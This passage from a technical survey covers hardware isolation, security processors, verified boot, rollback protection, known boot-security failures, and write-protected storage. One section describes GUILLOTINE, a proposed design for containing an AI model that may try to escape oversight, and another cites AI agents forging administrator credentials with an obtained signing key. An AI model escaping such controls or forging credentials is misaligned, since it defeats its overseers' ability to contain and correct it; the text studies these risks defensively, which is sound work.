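Other proofs establish that a domain without access cannot read the queue, write to it or change which domain holds it, and that the mailbox wipes its contents whenever its holder changes. The proofs use a method called *k*-induction. A tool checks that a property holds for the first *k* clock cycles, and that whenever it has held for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. Together, these checks prove that the property holds in every cycle. During this work, the team found and fixed an error in the lending logic.

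The prototype runs on a development board that combines an Arm processor with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. The Arm processor runs Linux. Seven simple microcontrollers on the FPGA run the other domains: two for security-critical programs, one for the resource manager, and four for input, output, storage and the network.

Yao and colleagues estimate that adding this hardware to a phone would take about 166 million transistors, or 1–2% of a modern chip, since recent phone chips have around 15 billion. They based the estimate on the FPGA resources they used and did not manufacture a chip. On-chip memory accounts for 162 million of the transistors, so the total depends mostly on how much memory the small domains need.

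Ordinary programs slowed down very little. A test that sorted files over the network took 3.86 seconds, compared with 3.84 when the same processor had full control of its devices. Security-critical programs were much slower. One that read a 1-megabyte file, computed its hash and sent the hash to a server took 1.75 seconds, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary program on the Arm processor. The hash alone took 1.21 seconds. At that rate, hashing a 1-gigabyte system update would take about 20 minutes. But the microcontrollers ran at only 100 MHz, and a commercial chip could include a dedicated hashing circuit.

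The prototype's domains are not completely separate. They all share one clock, and those on the FPGA share a power supply. An eighth microcontroller relays every domain's messages to the security chip, which the team emulated on a separate small computer. Every domain can reach this relay, which is not among the four components the team verified.

The owner must still trust the security-critical program, the start-up code, the security chip and the company that vouches for the hardware. A program that must run at regular intervals and keep its data between sessions, such as one that controls an insulin pump automatically, also depends on the resource manager and the storage domain. The design does not address physical attacks.

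### From protecting a program to controlling the machine

The split-trust machine protects a banking program from Linux, which is different from controlling what Linux installs. The storage domain could provide part of that control. Its software already ties each disk partition to one program, so a designer could reserve the boot partition for an update checker and give Linux the rest.

The storage domain would then have to withstand attack. It cannot start each session in a clean state, because the resource manager has to send it the access restrictions after every reset. Linux would also use it all day. Its service has 1,091 lines of code, excluding start-up and low-level support code. Nasahl and colleagues cite a typical rate of 1 to 25 bugs per 1,000 lines, which suggests between 1 and 27 bugs. That is too many to ignore, but few enough to find through close analysis.

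The Arm processor directly controlled the board's built-in flash memory and card reader, so Yao and colleagues could not use them for the storage domain and had to connect a separate card reader to the FPGA. A designer who adds a security processor to an existing computer may likewise have to rewire the boot storage, for instance by placing a chip between the main processor and the boot flash.

Even if the second processor controlled the storage, Linux would still determine which code runs in its own memory. To take over that decision too, the second processor needs some control over the processor running Linux.

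### Separate cores for an AI model

In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a machine to hold a deployed AI model that may try to escape, so their analysis treats the model as the attacker. The machine has *model cores*, which run only the model's code, and *hypervisor cores*, which run the software that supervises the model. Each group has its own caches and main memory, and the model cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory.

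The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. They can also lock its memory settings so that the model cannot create new executable memory or overwrite existing code. This lock covers the decision that the split-trust machine leaves to Linux.

The model cannot operate any device directly. To read from a disk, for example, it writes a request into a small memory region it shares with a hypervisor core, then sends that core an interrupt, a signal that calls for its attention. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the disk itself. It then puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core. A hardware filter limits how often the model can send interrupts, so it can't overwhelm the hypervisor.

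*GUILLOTINE* proposes a design but reports no prototype or measurements, and nobody appears to have published a working version since. The missing measurements matter because large models do most of their computation on graphics processors, which this design treats as devices, so every request to them would pass through a hypervisor core.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes a partly built system that uses a separate controller to take graphics processors away from an untrusted server, wipe them and run protected jobs on them. The system reduced throughput by about 12% when running neural networks and 10% when training them, which gives a rough indication of how much Guillotine might slow computation. Guillotine's slowdown could be greater, because its hypervisor has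 to monitor every exchange between the model and its devices.

Deciding which requests are acceptable is harder. Mickens and colleagues assign much of this work to a "misbehavior detector", which is part of the trusted computing base, but they don't specify how it works. The detector must be highly trustworthy because it has to interpret data produced by a hostile model. If the model asks to save a program it has written, the separate cores ensure that the program reaches the detector, but they don't help the detector determine whether the program is safe.

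The lock on executable memory suits a server that runs one fixed program better than a web browser, which routinely creates new executable memory to speed up the code in web pages. The lock also doesn't stop scripts, because the processor treats a script as data that an existing program reads.

### Security processors already in use

Commercial security processors are less separate than the split-trust machine, and they differ greatly in how much control they have. Apple's Secure Enclave is a small processor on the same chip as the main one. It runs its own microkernel-based operating system and protects keys, passcodes and face or fingerprint data.

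The Secure Enclave has no main memory chip of its own and uses a reserved region of the device's memory, according to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*. Each time it starts, it generates a random key, and a circuit uses the key to encrypt everything the Secure Enclave writes to that region. The circuit also detects changed data and, in newer versions, older copies that someone has put back. If a check fails, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. A compromised main processor that managed to alter this memory could therefore shut the Secure Enclave down but could not feed it false data unnoticed.

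The Secure Enclave's start-up process is a good model for an update checker. The main processor supplies the Secure Enclave's operating system, but permanent code in the Secure Enclave copies it into protected memory, checks the copy's hash and signature, and then runs that same copy. An attacker who controls the main processor therefore cannot swap the file after the check.

A recent attack gives some evidence that the separation works. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that some older Apple main processors have an unpatchable flaw in their start-up code. Attackers need physical access to exploit the flaw, and the attack did not compromise the Secure Enclave, although the researchers warned that it may open new ways to attack the enclave.

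AMD's Platform Security Processor is an Arm core on the same chip as the main x86 cores. It helps set up main memory, verifies firmware and then starts the x86 cores, which cannot run without it. It also manages the keys for SEV-SNP. Researchers who analysed its firmware in 2019 found what resembled a complete small operating system with unrestricted access to main memory. AMD had turned down requests to publish the source code in 2017.

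The counterpart on Intel machines is the Management Engine, a small computer usually built into the chipset, the circuitry that connects the main processor to many of its devices. It can reach main memory and the network, and it can run while the main processor is off. On many business computers, administrators use it to repair machines whose operating system no longer starts. In 2017 Intel fixed a flaw that made this remote management feature accept an empty reply as a valid login. Where the feature was switched on, an attacker could take control of it over the network without first breaking into the operating system.

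The Platform Security Processor has had serious flaws too. CTS Labs published several in 2018. Independent experts confirmed them but considered them less severe than the company claimed, because an attacker needed administrator rights to use them. That requirement gives little protection here, because the attacker may already have those rights. AMD fixed the flaws with firmware updates.

Both processors can reach the main processor's memory, so an attacker who takes over either one may gain more than by taking over the operating system. Apple's approach is more cautious. Its *Hardware security overview* states that security hardware should support only "limited and discretely defined functions", to give attackers less to exploit.

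### Two computers in one case

Microsoft programmer Raymond Chen made fun of a simple version of this idea in the company blog post *Crackpots in computer security* (2007). A correspondent had offered Microsoft a licence for "a complete solution to computer security", which was one case containing two processors, each with its own disk and connections. The owner would use the "fun" computer for games and the internet, and the "safe" one for personal finances. Chen replied that this was just two computers and a switch for sharing a keyboard, monitor and mouse. The only new part was putting both computers in one case.

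Chen was right that the idea was not new, since Rushby had taken physically separate computers as the starting point for secure design in 1981. But the post gives no argument that separation fails. Malware on the "fun" computer could not easily reach bank records on a computer with its own processor, memory and disk.

The proposal is far from a complete solution, for reasons the post doesn't mention. The "fun" computer still checks its own updates, so an attacker who takes it over gains everything described earlier. The "safe" computer also needs updates, and its owner will eventually want to open a downloaded bank statement on it. Both tasks require an outside connection or a way to move files across. The split-trust machine and Guillotine also put several computers in one case, and most of their design concerns what may pass between those computers.

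### Misuse through the interface

An attacker who hasn't broken into a security processor can still misuse it by sending it permitted requests. According to Apple, software can ask the Secure Enclave to encrypt or decrypt data with certain keys but can never extract those keys. This prevents an attacker from copying the keys and using them elsewhere. But malware on the device with the right privileges may be able to make the same requests as the software it has replaced.

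The AI agents that forged administrator credentials at OpenAI used a signing key they had obtained from a server. If a security processor had held the key, the agents could not have copied it. But if that processor had signed whatever the server sent, agents controlling the server could still have used it to sign the forged credentials. An update checker that signed any hash it was given would have the same weakness.

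*Demystifying the Secure Enclave Processor* (Black Hat, 2016), an outside study of Apple's chip, lists open questions about which services the processor offers, how software reaches them and what privileges they require. A designer should be able to answer these questions about any such processor.

One remedy is for the security processor to return as little as possible. When someone unlocks an iPhone with their face, the Secure Enclave returns only yes or no, according to 9to5Mac. Another is to limit the number of attempts. On newer devices, a separate storage chip counts passcode attempts. It raises the count before checking each guess, so cutting the power during a check should not give an attacker an uncounted guess. Once the count passes the limit, the chip erases the secret needed to unlock the data. Malware on the main processor can submit guesses but cannot reset the counter.

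Bugs in the code that reads requests are another danger. Nasahl and colleagues expect attackers to exploit such bugs in trusted programs, and note that the operating systems in protected areas often lack standard defences, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses. A separate processor running carelessly written software can therefore be easier to attack than a well-maintained kernel, even though fewer attackers can reach it.

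A separate processor also has less information about what the main processor is doing. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor that runs on its own processor and watches a PC's most privileged firmware, as described in *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring*. A snapshot of memory would not show which instructions the firmware had followed, so they modified the firmware to report its steps to the monitor. In a simulation, the monitor detected published attacks without false alarms.

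Chevalier and colleagues consider the message channel the only remaining way to attack the monitor and set four requirements for it. Nobody may change or delete a sent message, messages must arrive in order, only the genuine firmware may send them, and sending must be fast. An update checker can meet all but the third, because a compromised main processor can send anything the genuine update software could. The checker therefore cannot rely on any statement from the main processor, such as "the user approved this" or "this file has already passed".

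### What to move and how narrow to make the interface

A designer should move a decision to the security processor if that processor can make and enforce it using only data that it stores or can verify itself. Checking an update's publisher and version qualifies, because the security processor needs only the file, its signature, the accepted public keys and the lowest permitted version, and it can enforce the result if it alone can write to boot storage. Judging whether a running program looks suspicious does not, because the security processor would have to rely on the main processor's reports or gain access to the main processor's memory.

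The interface is narrow enough when the designer can list every message the main processor may send and show that none of them can cause unapproved code to be installed, even if an attacker chooses their contents, timing, order and number. The designer should probably drop any command whose worst result is hard to state.

For an update checker, the division could look like this:

| Task | Who does it | What crosses the boundary |
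|---|---|---|
| Finding and downloading the update | Main processor | The file and its signature, in blocks of fixed size |
| Checking publisher and version | Security processor, on its own copy of the file | "Accepted" or "refused" |
| Writing to boot storage | Security processor, from the copy it checked | "Finished" or "failed" |
| Changing the accepted keys or the checker's own code | Nobody, through this interface | Nothing |

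Publishers can help keep the checker simple by signing each update exactly as it will be stored. The checker then doesn't have to unpack or convert anything, which removes the code most likely to fail on a malformed file. If an update is too large for the checker's memory, the checker can write it to a spare area of storage that the main processor cannot access, check it there and only then mark it as ready to start.

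The security processor's powers also need limits. An update checker needs write access to boot storage, but it doesn't need to read main memory, use the network or control the main processor while it runs. A component that supervises running code, as in Guillotine, or checks the main processor's results, as in a design called TrustGuard, needs more access and more complex software. Such a component is safer as a separate domain with no write access to boot storage, because an attacker who takes it over still cannot install anything permanently.

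## Making sure the machine starts only approved firmware

A security processor can guard boot storage only if it starts running before any code an attacker may have changed. Soon after an ordinary PC powers on, its main processor runs the startup firmware stored in a memory chip called the boot flash, which an attacker may have rewritten.

Verified boot is a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. Vendors also call it secure boot or trusted boot. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, uses only "secure boot" in its specification because people interpret the other terms in different ways.

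### From power-on to the operating system

The process has to begin with code that nobody can change. Chip makers put a short program in read-only memory on the processor itself, where its contents are part of the circuit. This program needs a public key to check the next stage, but the maker sells the same chip to many computer manufacturers, each with its own key. Each manufacturer therefore records the hash of its key in *fuses*, tiny links on the chip that it can burn once and never restore. A start-up then runs roughly like this:

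1. The read-only code copies the first piece of firmware, and the public key stored beside it, from the boot flash into memory on the chip.
2. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to verify the firmware's signature.
3. The firmware sets up main memory and the devices, then verifies the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.
4. The boot loader verifies the kernel and hands over control.

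Intel's version, Boot Guard, adds two signed files between the fuses and the firmware. According to slides by the security company Binarly (2025), the fuses hold a hash for a "key manifest", and a second file, the "boot policy manifest", verifies the first block of firmware.

The firmware also has to protect the flash chip that stores it. Early in start-up, the flash is still writable so that the firmware can install an update. The firmware then locks the flash until the next reset, and it should do this before running any code from outside the flash, such as the boot loader or programs stored on expansion cards. To update the firmware, the operating system saves the update file to disk and restarts the machine, and the firmware verifies the file and writes it to the flash before setting the lock. If the firmware sets the lock too late, or fails to set it again when the machine wakes from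 sleep, an attacker who controls code that runs later can replace the firmware.

Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, keep one portion of their firmware read-only. Their design, described in Chromium's *Firmware Boot and Recovery*, isn't meant to stop someone who opens the case and rewires the chip to make that portion writable.

### An early full design

Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (1997), worked out most of this for the IBM PC. Their system, AEGIS, divided the start-up into levels, from a small trusted section of firmware (level 0) up to the operating system (level 4). Let *Lᵢ* be the code at level *i*, let *Vᵢ* be the check that level *i* performs on the next level, and let *Iᵢ* be true if level *i* is sound. Then:

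- *I₀ = true*
- *Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)*

The first line is an assumption, and the second is the rule that a level is sound only if the level below it is sound and has checked it. A single unchecked step therefore breaks the guarantee for everything above. The PC complicated this because its firmware passes control to each expansion card in turn and gets it back afterwards, so AEGIS checked every card's program separately and required all of them to pass.

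Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to the start-up of a PC with a 90 MHz processor, mostly for checking the kernel. Their prototype was still unfinished, but *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* (Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, 1998) reported a working one the following year. When a check failed, AEGIS fetched a sound copy of the damaged part instead of halting.

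The weak point of AEGIS was level 0, which shared a rewritable flash chip with the rest of the firmware. Arbaugh and colleagues assumed that no attacker would replace level 0. Read-only memory and fuses inside the processor make that assumption much safer, but they also make mistakes permanent. For example, AEGIS used the hash function MD5, for which attackers can now build pairs of different files with the same hash, and a chip with MD5 in its read-only code could never be repaired.

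Arbaugh and colleagues credited the first secure boot process to the computer scientist Yee. In Yee's version, a separate cryptographic processor took control of the machine first. Arbaugh's group rejected this approach because most computers would have needed a complete redesign.

### A chip between the processor and its firmware

Cloud companies design their own servers, so they could make that change. Google designed the first of its Titan chips in 2014. Titan is a small security processor that sits on the wires between a server's main processor and its boot flash. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes what happens at power-on:

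1. Titan holds the main processor in reset, so that it can't run any instructions.
2. Titan runs its own read-only code, tests its memory for tampering, and verifies and loads its own firmware.
3. Titan reads the main processor's boot flash and verifies the signature on its contents. Until this succeeds, the main processor has no access to the flash.
4. Titan releases the main processor, which starts from the firmware that Titan has just checked.

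Titan remains on those wires and verifies every firmware update before it reaches the flash. Malware with full control of the operating system can therefore send Titan a malicious image but can't write it to the flash. It also can't make the server unusable by filling the flash with nonsense. The lock on an ordinary PC is weaker because the main processor's firmware must set it correctly at every start.

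Titan's own check ends with the boot firmware. That firmware loads further software, and the main processor can send Titan hashes of that software to record. This practice, called measured boot, does not itself block anything. Google relies on a chain of signatures to check the later stages. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, a machine that fails any of these checks may not join the company's production network.

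Microsoft announced a similar chip, Cerberus, in November 2017 and contributed the draft specification to the Open Compute Project. Cerberus intercepts the main processor's access to the boot flash during start-up and while the machine runs. It follows NIST SP 800-193, a US guideline on protecting and recovering firmware. Microsoft's list of threats includes insiders with administrator rights and malware that exploits the operating system. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* explains that each chip holds a list of authorised firmware versions, and that a server can join the company's Azure cloud only after a separate service validates the chip's measurements.

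*Serial peripheral interface filter for processor security*, a Microsoft patent by Kelly, Weimer and colleagues (2020), describes a way to filter writes to the flash without slowing down every access. The processor sends commands to the flash one bit at a time, and a separate wire, called chip select, signals that a command is meant for the flash. The filter monitors the bits as they are sent. If it detects a forbidden command, such as a write to a read-only region, it switches off chip select before the last bit arrives. Flash chips discard incomplete commands, so the write never takes place. The filter can block erase and unlock commands in the same way.

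Kelly and colleagues also describe a version that uses two flash chips to install updates. The filter lets the new firmware be written only to the second chip, so the working copy on the first stays intact. It then holds the processor in reset and verifies the new firmware's signature. If the signature is valid, the filter connects the processor to the second chip. Otherwise the processor restarts from the old firmware, and the filter may wipe the rejected firmware.

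The gatekeeper's remaining weakness is its wiring to the flash. Google Cloud points out that someone who tampers with those wires can bypass an external chip, for example by sending it one firmware image and the processor another. Malware can't alter the wiring, so this matters mainly to owners who worry about tampering by repair staff or before delivery.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Trusting a security chip means trusting its design, which makers usually keep secret. Two projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish their designs. OpenTitan grew out of Google's work on Titan and is mainly a complete chip for the circuit board. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip makers build into their own processors, graphics chips and disk controllers, so an attacker can't easily reach the wires between it and the rest of the chip.

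| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the machine | A separate chip on the board; a version for building into larger chips also exists | A block inside a larger chip |
| Who runs it | lowRISC, a non-profit company, with Google and other partners | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, through the CHIPS Alliance |
| What is public | Hardware design, tests and documentation | Specification, hardware design, firmware and test results |
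| Use by late 2026 | Chromebooks since March 2026; Google data centres planned for 2026 | Data-centre chips; talks on version 2.2 scheduled for October 2026 |

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced the Chromebook chip, which Nuvoton manufactures. OpenTitan's developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night. The chip can also check signatures with SLH-DSA, a method meant to withstand quantum computers, which is a sensible precaution because the chip's read-only code has to last as long as the machine. The version for larger chips, Darjeeling, went to manufacture in October 2025, according to OpenTitan's timeline.

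Outsiders have also tested the finished chip. For *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC worked with Google and lowRISC. It opened up chips and attacked them with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and precise measurements of the signals they leak. The summary names no individual flaws, so readers can't judge how serious any findings were, but the tools are public, so other laboratories can repeat the tests.

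Caliptra began in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. Data-centre processors have billions of transistors, so Caliptra takes up little of the chip's area. The first version handled only identity and measurement, while version 2.1 is a complete security subsystem. The post reports "broad adoption" but lists no products. In August 2026 the CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a series of conference talks related to Caliptra, two of them on version 2.2. The speakers came from AMD, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other companies. This shows that large chip makers are involved in Caliptra, but it doesn't establish how many machines contain it.

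The two designs complement each other, and Google's server architecture uses both Titan chips and Caliptra. For an owner mainly worried about a compromised operating system, the chip on the board is more useful because it can stop bad firmware from reaching the flash. A block inside the processor is harder to bypass physically, but it generally checks firmware when the processor loads it, and by then an attacker may have overwritten the only good copy.

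### Old firmware with a valid signature

Suppose a publisher releases firmware version 7, later discovers a flaw in it that lets the operating system switch off the write lock, and fixes the flaw in version 8. Finding the flaw doesn't invalidate version 7's signature, so an attacker who controls the operating system can submit version 7 as an update, wait for the restart and then use the flaw.

The usual defence is a counter, *c*, that can only go up. Each image contains a security version number, *v*, in the part that the publisher signs, so nobody can change the number without invalidating the signature. The chip accepts an image, *m*, only if

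*Verify(public key, H(m), s) = true and v ≥ c.*

After version 8 starts successfully, the chip raises the counter to 8. If the attacker then submits version 7, the image passes the signature check, but the chip rejects it because 7 is less than 8. The chip still accepts the publisher's later versions.

If the chip raises the counter before version 8 is known to work, and version 8 fails to start, the machine has no firmware it may run. But until the chip raises the counter, version 7 remains installable. The main processor also shouldn't be able to set the counter directly, because malware could then raise it to 1,000 and lock out every genuine release. The chip should take the new value only from an image that it has verified and started.

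Fuses suit such a counter because nobody can restore a burned one. For the same reason, the counter can't use ordinary binary, since going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means clearing two bits. The simplest scheme burns one fuse for each step, so 32 fuses allow a count up to 32.

Publishers make the fuses last by raising the security version number only for releases that fix a vulnerability, as Google does for Titan's own firmware. With four such releases a year, 32 fuses would last eight years. Once all the fuses have burned, the counter stays at 32. The chip still rejects releases numbered below 32, but it can no longer block older releases numbered 32 or higher. If version 33 proves to be flawed, an attacker can downgrade the machine from version 34 to version 33.

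A designer can prepare for this by including spare key slots. The publisher moves to a new signing key, and the chip burns a fuse that retires the old key and everything signed with it. Alternatively, the designer can keep the counter in rewritable memory inside a security processor, where it can count almost indefinitely but depends on that processor's software. Google (2018) used its Titan M phone chip to store and enforce Android's rollback counters. A chip with neither option slowly loses its protection against rollback, and the owner eventually has to replace it or accept the risk. The chip should still accept updates, because being unable to install fixes is worse than being able to install an old version.

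### How the checks have failed

Attackers and researchers have got past verified boot without breaking the mathematics of digital signatures. One example involves microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out some of its instructions. Makers fix processor bugs by issuing signed microcode patches, which the processor checks before loading. Rizzo, Janke and colleagues at Google found a flaw, called EntrySign, that let them run their own microcode on every AMD processor from the Zen generation to Zen 4 and change what ordinary instructions do. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists Zen 5 as affected too.

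AMD's check mistakenly used a function called CMAC as a hash function, according to the researchers' explanation quoted by Openwall (2025). CMAC protects messages between two parties who share a secret key, and its security depends on that secrecy. Anyone who knows the key can write almost all of a file freely and then calculate one block that produces whatever result the processor expects. AMD had, since the first Zen chips, used an example key printed in a US government standards document, according to TechSpot.

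An attacker needs administrator rights to exploit EntrySign, as with the earlier flaws in AMD's Platform Security Processor. The full repair requires a firmware update from each computer's manufacturer. A gatekeeper gives only partial protection. Google Cloud notes that Titan's signature check is a second line of defence if a processor's own microcode check is faulty, but this covers only patches stored in the boot flash. An operating system can also load a patch straight into the running processor, where the patch lasts until the power goes off. Designers should therefore use standard cryptographic functions as intended, and have outsiders examine the check before it goes into millions of chips.

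Other failures came from careless handling of keys. On PCs, the UEFI Secure Boot standard governs which boot loaders the firmware will run. Hicks describes its hierarchy of keys in *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*. The computer's manufacturer holds the *platform key*, which authorises a *key exchange key*, which in turn authorises changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden software. Whoever has the private half of the platform key can add anything to the allowed list.

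Binarly's *PKfail* revealed in 2024 that hundreds of computer models shared platform keys created by firmware suppliers. Many were test keys with "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST" in their names, but manufacturers had shipped them in 813 products, according to Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024). More than a tenth of the firmware images Binarly scanned had such a key, and the affected releases ran from May 2012 to June 2024, according to Candid.Technology. The private half of one test key leaked publicly in 2023 (Binarly, 2025). No signature check can detect a stolen key, but a simple factory test that rejected any machine with a known test key would have caught the mistake.

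Owners could at least repair PKfail. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommended firmware updates and hosted a tool for replacing the platform key. When Boot Guard keys leaked, the affected machines had no such remedy, because the hash was in their fuses. According to Binarly's slides, this is why current devices are still vulnerable to a leak from years ago. Storing the key in rewritable memory would let owners replace it, but would also make it easier for attackers to replace. A chip with several fused keys that it can retire separately avoids both problems until the spares run out.

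BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling by late 2022, got past Secure Boot without a stolen key. It came with an old copy of the Windows boot loader, which had a valid Microsoft signature and a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The malware installed this copy, restarted the computer and used the flaw to run its own code before Windows loaded. Secure Boot allowed the old loader because it wasn't on the forbidden list. Microsoft had reason to hesitate to forbid old loaders, since doing so also stops old installation discs and recovery drives from working.

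The problem has recurred with other companies' software. In January 2025 Microsoft revoked a boot loader used in several system-recovery products. The loader carried Microsoft's signature but would start an unsigned program from a file beside it. These are rollback problems or similar ones. A forbidden list has to name each bad file or signer, and every computer must receive the new entries, while a counter excludes all of a publisher's older versions at once.

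The forbidden list was tested again in 2026, when the certificates that Microsoft had issued for Secure Boot in 2011 expired. According to Microsoft, the certificate that authorises changes to the two lists expired on 24 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) states that a computer without the replacements will still start and operate normally. Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* explains that such a computer will gradually fall behind on protections against new boot-level attacks.

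Letting such machines start was probably right, because blocking them would have disabled working computers on a fixed date. But the owner of a machine that missed the replacements may not notice that its forbidden list is going out of date. Most computers receive the new certificates through Windows Update, so a compromised operating system could withhold them like any other update. A security processor could detect that they were overdue if it had a clock that the main processor can't set.

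### Who may approve firmware

Verified boot can't distinguish malware from an operating system that the owner has chosen to install. This was already true of AEGIS, where any new operating system changed the boot loader and so failed the check. Critics of chips that enforce these checks object that they transfer control of a computer from its owner to its manufacturer. The manufacturer can then forbid rival software. It can also stop issuing updates, which leaves the owner with a working machine that nobody may repair and whose known security flaws stay open.

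The best answer is to let owners enrol their own keys, so that the chip enforces their choice of software as strictly as it would the manufacturer's. Arbaugh and colleagues were already developing a tool for administrators to add and remove signatures. OpenTitan supports "ownership transfer". Google says the owner then controls the update schedule and doesn't need a second signature from the vendor. Caliptra 2.1 has a similar feature.

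This works only if malware can't enrol a key too. A menu in the operating system wouldn't prevent that, because an attacker or an AI agent with administrator rights could click through it. The chip needs evidence that a person is physically there. On Google's Pixel phones, the Titan M chip has direct electrical connections to the side buttons, so a remote attacker can't fake a press. According to Chromium's *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)*, the security chip in Chromebooks normally requires physical presence before it unlocks its debugging functions, but it also accepts the removal of the battery, which malware can't do either.

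Physical presence doesn't prove ownership. Chromium's designers considered a malicious user who switches a borrowed device to developer mode, installs a trojan and hands the device back. A machine that runs on an enrolled key should therefore show this at every start, on a screen that the security processor controls. It should also erase stored secrets when the key changes.

Pressing a button on each server is impractical in a data centre with 100,000 of them. The operator can instead require that any order to change keys be signed with the current owner's key, and keep that key away from any computer the order affects. Google protects the key that signs Titan's own firmware this way. It keeps the key in an offline device, and several people have to agree before anyone can use it.

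## Controlling what can be written to storage and executed

Verified boot checks software as the machine starts. A server may then run for months, during which an attacker who takes over its operating system can write programs to disk or load code into memory without another check. Stopping this takes two mechanisms that keep working when the operating system is hostile. One controls writes to the part of storage that holds programs, and the other controls which memory the processor may run code from.

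The controls on what can be written to storage and what can be executed must both be outside the operating system. Jiang, Wang and Xu point out in *Stealthy Malware Detection and Monitoring through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction* that conventional anti-malware tools run inside the system they protect, so malware can detect and subvert them.

### A disk that refuses some writes

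A rootkit is malware that alters the operating system, often to hide itself. Butler, McLaughlin and McDaniel (2008), in *Rootkit-Resistant Disks*, doubted that anyone could keep rootkits out of a running system, so they tried to keep them off the disk. In their design, the disk's controller, a small processor inside the disk, decides which writes to accept. The administrator authorises changes by plugging a physical token, such as a USB stick, into the disk, and the main processor can't read the token.

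1. The administrator inserts the token and installs the operating system. The controller labels every block of storage written during this time.
2. The administrator removes the token. The controller now refuses any write to a labelled block, whatever privileges the software requesting it has.
3. To upgrade the system, the administrator restarts the computer in a safe state, inserts the token, installs the new version and removes the token again.

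Let *label(b)* be the label of block *b*, and let *t* be the label on the inserted token. The controller accepts a write only if

*label(b) = none, or label(b) = t, or label(b) = always writable.*

The third case covers records that the operating system has to update constantly, such as the file system's journal of recent changes.

The token also solves a problem for every component that controls writes to storage. A disk receives commands to write certain bytes to certain blocks, but the commands don't indicate whether the bytes belong to a holiday photo or the login program. Butler and colleagues call this the semantic gap. Their controller doesn't need to interpret files, because it identifies the blocks that matter by when the administrator uses the token.

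The team built a prototype from a cheap network storage device with a 266 MHz processor, an ordinary external disk and USB sticks. The checks made creating a file system 0.8% slower, a simulated mail server 1.4% slower, and copying a complete Linux system of 949,657 files 2.2% slower. The labels for a system of nearly 4 gigabytes took up less than 40 kilobytes. Blocks stay locked after the operating system deletes the files in them, but this wasted less than 1% of the partition after two full upgrades. The baseline was a slow disk behind a network cable, so the percentage slowdowns could be higher on a fast modern drive with an equally slow controller.

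To test the protection, the team infected the machine with Mood-NT, a real Linux rootkit. The rootkit took over the running kernel by replacing some of the functions programs use to request its services. It then tried to replace *init*, the first program Linux starts, but the disk blocked the write, and the rootkit was gone after a restart.

This result covers only one rootkit. It may extend to others, because a popular scanner looked for traces of 44 known rootkits in more than 150 files and directories that the disk would protect. But the people who wrote those rootkits had no reason to avoid the protected areas, and an attacker who knew about the disk would look for another hiding place.

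The token's main weakness is that it approves everything written while it is inserted. If an upgrade contains a trojan, the disk protects the trojan too. An administrator who inserts the token while a compromised system is running gives the attacker the same access, so Butler and colleagues wanted upgrades to begin with a safe restart. The disk also doesn't protect the startup firmware, which needs a chip that guards the boot flash. The group later extended the idea in two papers. *Firma* (Butler, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2009) describes secure boot built on the disk, and *SwitchBlade* (Butler, McLaughlin and colleagues) describes tokens that carry policies to separate several operating systems on one disk.

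### Unlocking storage from a protected program

A small protected program, rather than a person with a token, can decide when to unlock the disk. In *TEE-aided Write Protection Against Privileged Data Tampering*, Zhao and Mannan (2019) examined where such a program could run. Running it in a protected area of the main processor isn't enough with an ordinary disk, because the operating system can send the disk its own commands as soon as the program stops. Either the hardware must permanently close the connection between the operating system and the disk, or the disk must be able to identify the sender of each command.

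Their system, Inuksuk, takes the second approach with parts already on sale. It uses a self-encrypting drive, which can leave a partition readable but refuse writes to it until it receives a password. The password is a long random number that no person knows. It sits in the computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that releases the password only when hashes of the running software match the recorded values. Saving files then works like this:

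1. A driver suspends the operating system.
2. The processor starts Inuksuk's updater in a clean state, using a feature that Intel calls TXT and AMD calls SVM. Nothing else runs at the same time.
3. The TPM confirms that the updater is genuine and releases the password.
4. The updater unlocks the partition, copies the files and locks the partition again.
5. The operating system resumes.

Zhao and Mannan designed Inuksuk to protect documents from ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. They explicitly excluded programs and the operating system. Inuksuk accepts any new file but saves it as an additional version, so malware can add bad copies but can't destroy good ones. That rule would not work for software, because the attacker's goal is to add a program. A designer who adapted Inuksuk to guard programs would have to make the updater check each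 file's publisher and version before writing it.

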